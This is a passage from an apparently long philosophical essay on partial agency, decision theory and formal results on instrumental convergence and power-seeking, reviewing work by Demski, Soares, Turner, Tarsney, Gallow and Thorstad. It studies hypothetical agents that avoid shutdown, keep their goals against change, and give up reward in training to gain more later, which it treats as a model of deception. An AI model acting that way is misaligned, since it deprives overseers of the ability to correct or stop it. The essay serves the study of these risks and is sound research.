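Demski asked why those models in particular would do better. Every model in the population faces the easier question, so models with a low value benefit just as much. Ofer agreed that the example was wrong and marked the original argument as incorrect.

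The free-riders can benefit only if the models share an environment, and the learners in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues each had their own. Hamilton described a similar separation in nature. If animals mate only with their neighbours, a mutant Y first wipes out the population where it arose, and normal animals from elsewhere move into the empty space. The damage then falls mainly on the mutation's carriers, so selection can work against it.

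### Firms that share a resource

Competition between firms can also destroy what they all depend on. Suppose ten equal firms fish the same waters, and each tonne of fish left in the water becomes 1.3 tonnes by the next year. A sole owner who left a tonne would get back all 1.3 tonnes, but one of the ten firms would get back only 0.13 tonnes, and its rivals would catch the rest. A firm that leaves fish behind therefore earns less than its rivals and may eventually be unable to replace its boats.

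Fleets from several countries caught more than 800,000 tonnes of cod off Newfoundland and Labrador in 1968. The stock later collapsed, and Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, which put tens of thousands of people out of work. Competition was only one cause. Canada had controlled most of these waters since 1977, but its scientists overestimated the stock in the 1980s and the government allowed catches that were too large.

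Firms can overfish without being partial agents. A firm that values only its own profits could foresee the collapse, account for every effect of its catch on those profits, and still fish as much as it can, because in the example nine-tenths of the loss falls on other firms. The fishery therefore shows that a market can select for behaviour that destroys a shared resource, but it is weaker evidence that the market produces partial agents. Unlike genes, firms can also see the problem and agree on catch limits.

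### Humans as a counterexample

Humans came from the same process as the mutant Y, yet they save for retirement and plant trees for their grandchildren. Selection for relative success can produce foresight when the downsides and benefits of an action fall on the same genes. For example, a squirrel that buries nuts uses time and energy in autumn, then eats most of the nuts itself in winter. Its lifetime works like a long episode, and a human lifetime, which includes years of raising children, works like a much longer one.

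But people also use their foresight for purposes that selection never favored. Many use contraception, which usually reduces the number of copies of their genes in the next generation. People can also plan an extinction, whereas the selection that produced them causes extinctions without foresight. Simoni and colleagues, for example, ran 10,000 simulations, each covering 30 generations, of a mosquito population that they meant to eliminate to prevent malaria.

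This is strong evidence against assuming that a partial selection process can produce only partial agents. It doesn't refute Demski, who had made an exception for organisms that can change the rules of the game, but it makes his claim less useful to engineers. Rohin Shah accepted that learning algorithms can favour partial agency but doubted that this would help with powerful AI. He expected every kind of partial agency that designers could encourage either to handicap the system too much or to fail, for instance if the system's power came from an inner optimizer. Humans are an example of such a failure, since their brains search for ways to reach goals other than spreading their genes.

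Even so, humans are far from full agency. Many people are inconsistent in the same way as the robot that kept putting off its pruning. They would rather have 100 coins today than 110 tomorrow, but they would choose 110 coins in 31 days over 100 in 30. Someone who discounted each day's delay at the same rate would not reverse their preference like this.

People who notice their own impatience often restrict their later choices. They have savings deducted from their wages, or put money in an account that charges for early withdrawal. This is the push toward consistency that Demski expected from instrumental convergence, but a fully consistent agent wouldn't need such restrictions. They limit how far people can act on their impatience without removing it, and they help only with temptations people foresee.

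*Partial Agency* mentions another pressure on impatient agents, exploitation by patient ones. Someone who lends 100 coins today for 110 tomorrow profits on each loan. People are still impatient after lenders have profited from their impatience for thousands of years, even though Omohundro's argument implies that competition should tend to remove a weakness that others exploit. One possible reason is that losing money to a lender doesn't reliably leave a person with fewer descendants than their neighbours, so natural selection has little to act on.

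## An agent that expects to meet Newcomb's problem

People lock up their savings to protect themselves from their own impatience, but a perfectly patient agent that always wants the same thing can also have a reason to bind its later self. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969. It is also the strongest support for the idea that partial agents turn themselves into full ones, because the agent can see in advance what it will lose by ignoring a channel.

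In the version of Newcomb's problem in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the choice, filled the boxes and left. She put the $1,000,000 in box B only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind.

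### Which connections count as influence

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by its effects. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B, so a causal agent treats the probability that the box is full, q, as fixed. Taking only box B is then worth 1,000,000q dollars on average, and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so the agent takes both.

Evidential decision theory values an act by everything the act is evidence for. If the agent takes one box, the box is 99% likely to be full, so that choice is worth $990,000. If it takes both, the box is only 1% likely to be full, and the choice is worth $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes one box.

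But an evidential agent can also count too much. Suppose a lesion makes people want to smoke and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while people without it get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself is harmless. An agent that values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000 loses nothing by smoking, yet a simple evidential agent refrains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. (Some refined versions of the theory let the agent smoke, but they also make it take both boxes.)

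Yudkowsky and Soares use a causal agent's own standards to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem, by asking which contracts the agent would sign. It would sign a contract to take one box if the contract took effect before the prediction, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would refuse to sign a contract not to smoke, because signing would not change whether it has the lesion.

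In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible observation. In Newcomb's problem the best policy is to take one box, since the predictor responds to the policy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's closely related functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting effects through the predictor's model of that procedure as well as through the agent's own action. This agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

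An updateless agent takes account of its influence even on possibilities it knows did not happen. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) show this with another problem in *Understanding Trust*. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it $10, so causal and evidential agents refuse. Judged before the flip, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays. In the discussion of *Partial Agency*, Demski largely accepted that an idealized updateless agent is the best picture of full agency.

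### The same agent, twenty years apart

Suppose a causal agent learns today that it will meet the predictor in year 20, and that she will examine it shortly before then. If it binds itself today to take one box, it can expect $990,000. If it doesn't, it knows it will take both boxes and the predictor will probably foresee this, so it can expect $11,000. It would therefore give up to $979,000 of its year-20 winnings for a binding contract.

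In year 20, the predictor has filled the boxes and taking both brings in an extra $1,000, so the agent would pay almost that much to escape the contract. It is dynamically inconsistent, like the robot that put off its pruning. The robot was inconsistent because its weights on the coins changed from one morning to the next. This agent has valued money in the same way throughout, but in year 20 the prediction lies in its past, so the agent no longer treats it as something its choice can affect.

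*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what each act would lead to. A causal agent works out the effects of its acts from the present onward, so its target can change over time even if its preferences stay the same.

Many philosophers would deny that the agent makes any mistake in year 20. The simplest argument for taking both boxes, as Schwarz explains in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know of a specific alternative that would leave you better off. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational people. She could have rewarded those who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would take that as a reason to choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor rewards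 a method of deciding, while Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, however they reach the decision. Schwarz also discusses the philosopher Arif Ahmed's argument that whatever supports the rule for single acts supports a similar rule for sequences of choices, and causal agents seem to break that second rule.

If the defenders of two-boxing are right, a causal agent in year 20 has no channel to ignore. But both sides can agree that the agent gains by binding itself today, and the argument from instrumental convergence depends only on that gain.

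Demski pointed out that a learner can learn by trial and error to take both boxes. Suppose the predictor knows what the learner usually does but can't foresee the occasional random experiments it needs to learn. While the learner usually takes one box, box B is full, and experimenting with both boxes earns $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. So it learns to take both. The predictor then leaves box B empty, and experimenting with one box earns nothing instead of $1,000. The learner's earnings fall from $1,000,000 a round to $1,000, much as the stallholder lost money by improving his choice each morning. If the predictor could foresee the experiments too, an ordinary reinforcement learner would easily learn to take one box.

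Repeated meetings give even a causal agent a reason to take one box, because a good record makes the predictor more likely to fill the box next time. Demski noted that this reason disappears if the agent discounts the future and the meetings are far enough apart. For an agent that halves the value of money for each year of delay, $1,000,000 at a meeting nine years away counts for about $1,953 now, which is more than the $1,000 in box A. If the next meeting is ten years away, the $1,000,000 counts for about $977, so the agent takes both boxes. Even if taking one box once secured the $1,000,000 at every later meeting, ten years apart, the total would count for only about $978.

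Yet the agent would still like to bind itself, before the next meeting, to taking only one box. If the predictor can see the contract, the agent gains about $1,000,000 and gives up $1,000 at the same meeting, so the discount shrinks both by the same proportion. Discounting at a constant rate normally keeps an agent's plans consistent, but this agent takes both boxes at every meeting while wishing that it would take only one at all later meetings.

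### Where self-modification stops

An agent that can rewrite its own program doesn't need a contract. Omohundro's argument suggests that such an agent would find the weakness and repair it. Soares and Fallenstein agree that it would repair much of the weakness, but they show that a causal agent would leave some of it in place and even resist attempts to remove what remains.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1, and someone copies it at time 2. Each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1, a causal agent rewrites itself to cooperate because it sees that this would change both copies and earn it 2 instead of 1.

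Suppose the agent missed that chance. At time 3, each copy treats the other's decision as independent of its own. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 2p and defecting earns 2p + 1. Each copy therefore doesn't change its program and later defects, even though the copies are identical and would both have made the same change.

A causal agent thus rewrites itself to respect only those predictions that the rewrite can affect. Decision theorists often call the result "son of CDT" (causal decision theory). According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the new agent takes one box if the predictor examined the new program, but both if she examined the original program and worked out what its successor would do. Any further agents it builds keep the same cut-off.

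The new program needs this exception, rather than a simple rule to take one box, because the rewrite can't change what is in boxes that were filled on the basis of the old program. In that case, a successor that takes both boxes earns $1,000 more than one that takes only one. The exception depends on which version of the program the predictor used, not just on when it filled the boxes. If a predictor copied the old program the day before the rewrite and used the copy to fill the boxes a year later, the new agent would still take both.

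Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail problem shows what this can cost. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original program and a virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each. Once the researcher releases the virus, only a payment of $100 million from the agent can stop it. The researcher releases it only after concluding from the original program that the agent will pay. Before the release, the agent can rewrite itself so that it never pays blackmailers.

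An agent that took account of the prediction would make the change. The researcher would foresee this from the original program and not release the virus. But a causal agent reasons that the researcher is studying an old copy, which its rewrite can't affect. If the virus comes, the rewritten agent will refuse to pay and lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The causal agent might therefore pay up to $49 million to avoid the improvement. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that intelligent agents will try to get better at hitting their present targets but "would not by default change their original optimization targets".

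The program a causal agent ends up with also depends on which problems it expects to face. If it expected a predictor to reward agents that choose alphabetically, it would rewrite itself to choose alphabetically. It adopts whichever program will cause the best results from that point on, which is the same program an updateless agent would use only in some environments. Expecting Newcomb's problem therefore gives a causal agent a reason to modify itself, but the change removes only part of its partiality, and its successor has no reason to remove the rest.

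### An agent that cares only about the present step

The same limit applies to how far ahead an agent looks. In Demski's notation, let fₙ(i) be the weight that an agent's nth decision gives to the ith reward. Suppose a rewrite would change each reward i by Δᵢ. The rewrite is then worth

Σ fₙ(i) Δᵢ

to the agent making the decision, where the sum runs over all rewards. The weights in this sum are the agent's present ones. The weights that the rewrite would install matter only through the behaviour they lead to.

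If the agent has absolute myopia, fₙ(i) is 1 for the reward at the present step and 0 for all others, so the sum is Δₙ. A rewrite that gave the agent a longer horizon would usually change only later rewards, so it would have no value to this agent, or negative value if it took any effort. Instrumental convergence therefore gives the agent no reason to become far-sighted.

But the agent has no reason to stay short-sighted either. If someone offered it one coin now to rewrite itself so that it cared about the next thousand years, it would accept. Designers who rely on an agent's myopia would also have to prevent such offers, including accidental ones.

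A short-sighted agent might also act as if it were far-sighted without changing its values. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Xu and Hubinger, describes an agent with a button that gives a reward of 1 now and −10 at the next step. An agent that counts only its present reward seems certain to press it. Xu and Hubinger would like agents that reliably press the button, because they treat not pressing it as a simple model of deception, in which a system gives up some reward in training to gain more later.

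Now suppose the agent at each step knows that the agent at the previous step reasoned in exactly the same way. If it presses, its predecessor almost certainly pressed too, so its reward is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor almost certainly refrained, and its reward is 0. Refraining is better by 9, so the agent refrains for the sake of its own reward. This also protects the reward at the next step, even though the agent gives no weight to later rewards.

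This requires an agent that treats its predecessor's choice as depending on its own, as evidential and updateless agents can. A causal agent treats the predecessor's choice as fixed and gains 1 by pressing, whatever happened earlier. Cooperation may also break down if the agent at each step knows its position in the sequence. The agent at the first step has no predecessor, so it presses. The agent at the second step can work this out, so it has nothing to lose by pressing, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

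Even a causal agent might refrain from pressing the button if it doesn't know which step it is at. In Xu and Hubinger's example, pressing takes 10 from every step after the thousandth, instead of only from the next one. An agent that assigns probability P to being past that point expects 1 − 10P from pressing, so it refrains if P is above 10%.

Some decision theorists make a similar point about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. Let s be the probability that it is the simulation, and suppose the simulated agent cares about the real one's money. Taking one box then gains $1,000,000 with probability s and gives up $1,000 with probability 1 − s. So even an agent that counts only what its act causes does better in expectation by taking one box if s is greater than 1 in 1,001.

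Xu and Hubinger suggest that the remedy may be a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. An agent that followed it would defect against its copies, always take both boxes, and never wonder which step it is in. It would also never rewrite itself into a different kind of agent or build one. They note that causal decision theory has several of these properties but lacks the last, because a causal agent expects to do better after a rewrite. But it expects this only if it gives some weight to later rewards. An agent that considered only the causal effects of its actions on its present reward would press the button and would have no reason to change itself unless the change increased that reward.

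### Shah's prediction

Shah's prediction that a reasoning model will move toward full agency by itself applied only to models with a simple goal that covers the whole history of the universe. An agent that counts only its present reward doesn't meet this condition. It can follow Shah's reasoning and conclude that a far-sighted agent would collect more reward over the whole history, but it doesn't value that total. In the button example, the agent cooperates because of its beliefs about its predecessor, and it stops cooperating as soon as those beliefs change.

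Even if the agent's goal covers all of history, the prediction needs a further assumption about which channels the agent counts. A causal agent with such a goal would not press the button, because it gives full weight to the loss of 10. It would also prepare itself for every future prediction. But it would still give in to retro blackmail, because by its own standard, refusing to pay only makes things worse.

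Shah might reply that real systems won't follow causal decision theory so rigidly. Soares and Fallenstein themselves call a perfect causal agent impractical and use it to show what cruder methods would approximate. A system without a fixed method might accept the arguments for one-boxing, as some people do. That would bring it closer to full agency, but by changing its mind about what its choices influence. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain such a change, because it concerns only how an agent pursues its goal given the influence it already believes it has.

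### Agents that trust their successors

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, addresses whether an agent that became updateless would stay that way. It says that an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it over time. Causal decision theory does not tile in Newcomb's problem, because today's agent wants to change what the agent in year 20 will do.

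Their first theorem concerns an updateless agent, which chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on how the agent behaves and not on how it produces that behaviour. For any policy that includes rewriting the agent's program, another policy then produces the same behaviour without the rewrite and does equally well. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

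Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because no realistic agent could work out its response to every possible situation in advance. They also consider an earlier version of updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and can't remember the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks that its other choice is red with probability r, pressing red has an expected value of $5r and pressing green has an expected value of $10(1 − r). It presses red if r is above two-thirds, and would then gain from a rewrite that made it press green both times.

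To rule this out, the theorems for this version have to assume that the agent's separate choices fit together. The most realistic of them lets the agent trust later choices it can't predict, as long as it knows they will come from the same decision rule. But each rewrite in this theorem can change only one response, and the agent must be able to judge how good its later choices will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

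The theorems show that an updateless agent can be stable under self-modification, at least under strong assumptions, but not that other agents would become updateless. Son of CDT is also stable, since its successors keep its cut-off. Two agents with the same goal could therefore both keep their own programs and still respond differently to the researcher with the virus.

A deeper problem is that the updateless agent acts on the beliefs it had before it observed anything, and those beliefs may not be reasonable. A real agent learns by thinking as well as by observing. It may be unsure what follows from facts it already has, which researchers call logical uncertainty. Finding out may take hours of calculation, and its beliefs before then may be almost arbitrary. A policy based on those early beliefs may make no sense, but the agent may lose the benefits of being updateless if it relies on everything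 it has since worked out.

Demski and colleagues illustrate what they want with a variation on the coin problem. The coin may be biased, and the agent watches some practice flips before the one that counts. In one version, the predictor asks what the agent would do after exactly those flips, so the agent should use them to estimate the probability of heads and pay the $10 only if the estimate is below 10/11. In the other version, the predictor averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, so the agent should ignore the flips and always pay. The best updateless agent therefore acts as if it had learned from the evidence exactly when the predictor's reasoning takes that evidence into account.

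They would like an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, but nobody has worked out how. One difficulty is defining what counts as an observation when the agent has only been thinking. Another is that a full description of the agent's beliefs is much larger than any statement it has beliefs about. So if Shah's argument persuaded an agent to become fully updateless, the agent would have no finished design to adopt.

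Earlier work on self-trust required an agent to prove that its successors would reason correctly. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle to such proofs. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, wrote that he had lost interest in that approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough. He also knew of nobody else still working on the problem, and thought the theorems were still far from yielding concrete advice.

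Progress since then has been modest. Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, describes a second paper in which rewrites are no longer a special class of actions that always work as intended. Instead, any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski called this an incremental improvement. An unreviewed working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, is an attempt to weaken the assumption that the agent can judge its later choices perfectly. On the *Abram Demski* page of MATS, a mentoring programme, Demski writes that there are "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another. This description of his research was still online in July 2026.

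## An agent choosing how many options to keep open

An agent can gain by preparing for its later choices even if nobody is trying to predict them. Suppose a traveller is moving to a new town and has to take one of two trains. The first goes straight to Ashby. The second goes to a junction, where the traveller can change for Barton, Colby or Dalby. We know nothing about the traveller's tastes, so we treat the value of living in each town as an independent random draw from the same range.

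If the traveller plans ahead and the trains are equally comfortable, the second train is the better choice whenever the best of the four towns lies beyond the junction, which happens with probability 3/4. A traveller with absolute myopia cares only about the train ride, because it comes next. If the comfort of each train is also a random draw, unrelated to the towns, this traveller takes the second train with probability 1/2.

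The planner is likely to choose the train with more options because one of those options is likely to be what they want, not because they value options for their own sake. Several researchers have used this idea to prove theorems about instrumental convergence.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known results in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal agent maximizes its total reward, discounted by γ at each step. Turner and colleagues asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

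They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect from s onward, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If all values are uniform draws between 0 and 1 and the traveller stays in the chosen town for good, the junction has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three draws. The train to Ashby has a power of 0.5.

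The main argument uses symmetry. Suppose an arrangement of values makes the Ashby train better. If we swap the comfort of the two trains, and the value of Ashby with the value of Barton, the junction train becomes better, because it now offers everything the Ashby train did before the swap, and Colby and Dalby as well. Each arrangement that favours Ashby therefore has its own partner that favours the junction. For any list of values, wherever they came from, at least as many arrangements favour the junction as favour Ashby.

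The true share can be much larger than half. If the trains are equally comfortable and the four towns have different values, there are 24 ways to assign the values to the towns, and 18 of them (three-quarters) favour the junction. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, similarly proved that in a toy environment where the agent can shut itself down, it gets the highest average reward by avoiding shutdown for at least three-quarters of the arrangements of any reward function.

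Turner and colleagues' own result about shutdown also concerns agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of several other states, most reward functions favour one of those. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies immediately stays on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

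### As the discount factor falls

The planner and the myopic traveller are the two ends of a scale. Let x₁ and x₂ be the comfort of the two trains, and a, b, c and d the values of the towns. A traveller who stays in the chosen town for good prefers the second train if

x₂ + w max(b, c, d) > x₁ + wa, where w = γ/(1 − γ).

With uniform draws, the traveller has about a 74.9% chance of taking the second train when γ is 0.9, 67.5% when γ is 0.5, and 52.7% when γ is 0.1. When γ is 0, the chance is exactly 50%. Turner and colleagues make the same point about their own example. At γ = 0, an optimal agent considers only the reward in the next state, so if rewards follow the same distribution everywhere, two actions that lead to different next states are equally likely to be best.

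But the junction's power is 0.75 for every γ above zero. A very short-sighted traveller could get that power as easily as a planner, but has almost no reason to prefer it.

Even a far-sighted agent doesn't always choose the more powerful position. Suppose a traveller can go to a central station with routes to three towns, or take a shortcut to a smaller station with routes to only two of them. The central station has more power, 0.75 against 0.67, but it is the better choice only if the third town is the best, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise, going through the central station is a detour. Turner and colleagues use a similar case in an appendix to show that the definition of power doesn't by itself make seeking power optimal.

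Another appendix considers agents that can't work out the best policy. Someone in a shop that sells a winning lottery ticket could choose that ticket, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second kind of power, based on the best policy the agent knows. An agent can increase this kind of power by learning, without moving to a different state.

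They warn that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. The theorems assume optimal behaviour and an agent that can observe its whole environment, and they don't show when one agent's power comes at another's expense. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. But an agent with γ = 0 can behave optimally and still be indifferent to the junction, so the assumption of optimal behaviour isn't what makes the agent care about it.

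### Four kinds of power

Reinforcement learning assumes that an agent adds up rewards over time. Tarsney drops this assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) and uses decision trees, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random. Tarsney requires only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no range of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

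A goal is *weakly* convergent if such an agent, choosing between two positions, is always at least as likely to choose the one that ranks higher by that goal as the other. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent always chooses that position with probability 1.

Tarsney then compares positions by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He gives four definitions of when one position has more power than another.

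| Definition | The more powerful position offers | Type of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | lotteries that extend beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | every lottery the other offers, and more, once the outcomes are relabelled | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | lotteries that extend beyond the other's in every direction, once the outcomes are relabelled | Strict |

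Interiority fits the case of money. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and you can give any one of them a 60% chance and the others 20% each. With more money, you could raise your favourite's chance to 80% and lower the others to 10% each. You would benefit regardless of which outcome you prefer, unless you are indifferent between all three. You would also take some risk to get the money. If you value your favourite outcome at 1 and everything else at 0, you would accept up to a 25% risk of losing any chance of your favourite, since 75% of 80% is 60%.

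Under the third definition, we can compare the junction with the direct train, because the junction offers everything the direct train does if we relabel Ashby as Barton. The definition guarantees only weak convergence because extra options are sometimes useless. In Tarsney's example, one position gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the second position includes the first. But its extra lottery only shifts more probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2, which doesn't help an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2. That agent chooses the first position, an agent with the opposite preference chooses the second, and the two preferences are equally likely.

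Tarsney uses the first two definitions to support familiar claims about instrumental convergence. Survival gives an agent more power if a living agent could do nothing and get the same result as a dead one. Free information never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can ignore it. He admits these two definitions are very demanding, since real choices nearly always close off some possibilities.

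### Why power can't rank every choice

A score for power would be more useful if it could rank any two positions, but Tarsney proved that no such complete ranking can be even weakly convergent under his assumptions.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position I, the agent can rule out one outcome and then gets each of the other nine with equal probability. In position J, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers I, because it is certain to be happy there, while in J its chance is 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers J, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9.

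The position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on whether such agents are usually easy or hard to please. Tarsney's assumptions don't determine which, so neither position can count as more powerful.

Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position can be better for it. Nearly absolute power is almost as good. If the agent could bring about any outcome with 99% probability, its expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1 would be within 0.01 of the most any position could give it.

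Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts more if future AI systems have a real chance of near-absolute power. It predicts less if many others limit what any one system can do, and if seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. He adds that power needn't come at anyone else's expense. For example, if a group of friends ordering pizza would all accept any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

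### When the useful thing isn't worth pursuing

Even if power would help an agent, getting it may require giving up something the agent values more. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that he could use a billion dollars but is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He argues that predictions about AI require the claim that power is rational to pursue, not just that it would be useful to have.

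Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. In a single decision with no later choices, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. But if there are more than two, she is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An act with many possible results is usually close to average for her, so it is less often the best than an act with one certain result, which could be wonderful or terrible. This gives little support to the usual list of convergent goals. Improving her own intelligence, for example, might leave more to chance, since Sia can't be sure what she would then decide to do.

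Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices. One is toward having more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others, she takes today's with a probability of 1/10, for the same reason that the planner usually takes the train to the junction. The other is toward keeping her desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose she can choose between two outcomes if she keeps her present desires, but would certainly end up with a third if she changed them. If the outcomes' values are independent draws, she keeps her desires with a probability of 2/3.

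But a bias toward later choices can favor risking death. In Gallow's Russian roulette example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play, with a 1/6 risk of death and more choices if she survives. Suppose she can choose between three outcomes if she survives, and that every value, including that of death, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Playing is then worth (1/6)(1/2) + (5/6)(3/4), or about 0.71, on average. Since the safe option's value is also drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, she plays with a probability of about 71%.

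Tarsney's argument for survival conflicts with this mainly because he assumes an agent could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing as it would get after death. Gallow lets Sia care about the difference between the two, which makes them different outcomes, so Sia can no longer get everything by living that it could get by dying. Gallow's version is more general, but it treats being dead as no more likely to be bad for Sia than any other result, which seems unrealistic for a system with work to finish.

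Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means the ability to achieve your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful only in the sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but still informative, because they imply that an agent may accept sacrifices or risks to reach a more powerful position. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Gallow's main point still holds, because how much risk an agent accepts depends on what it wants and what else it could do.

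### From some power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a third claim to Gallow's two. He calls the first two Goal Realization, the claim that some things would help many agents achieve their goals, and Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those things. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is the claim that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs this third claim, and that none of the leading arguments establishes it. For example, money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

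Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a nation-state can seek power without trying to destroy every rival, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

Thorstad has two objections to counting reward functions. For the first, he imagines adding a place called Dreamland to Turner and colleagues' environment. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely between many harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If the agent at the junction chooses between three towns and a Dreamland of 100 states, and every state's value is an independent draw, it enters Dreamland with probability 100/103, or about 97%. On this reasoning, we could make dangerous agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland.

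The natural reply is that a sensible agent would see hardly any difference between one sheep and another. If all 100 states have the same value, they count as one outcome against three, and the agent enters with a probability of 1/4. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but says it gives up the counting argument. The reply does show that we can't count options without knowing which differences the agent cares about. A defender could still argue that a running system's possible futures differ in far more ways that matter to typical goals than the states in Dreamland do. But symmetry alone can't establish this claim about goals.

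Thorstad's other objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by rearranging its reward function. Suppose a traveller values Ashby at 4 and the other towns at 3, 2 and 1. The junction is the better choice under most rearrangements of these numbers, but this traveller still goes to Ashby. The rearrangements would matter if the traveller could easily have had any of those tastes instead. Thorstad denies that this is true of people raised to be decent, or of capable systems trained on reasonable data. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and adding further crimes to his list of options wouldn't make him much more likely to commit one.

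Turner and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. They note that designers try to choose good reward functions, which makes some arrangements more likely than others, but that it may be hard to find arrangements that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore about how closely training can control a system's goals. Thorstad cites the language model GPT-4o, which rejected his suggestion that it might give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence, because an answer to a hypothetical question shows that the model can recognise the moral objection but doesn't show how it would act during a long task.

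### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but some philosophers reject it too. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but doesn't require it to keep those goals. Suppose an agent wants to plant trees and gives up this goal at noon. It plants trees until noon, then stops because it no longer wants to plant them, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that keeping the goal would have led to more trees, and deny only that giving it up is irrational.

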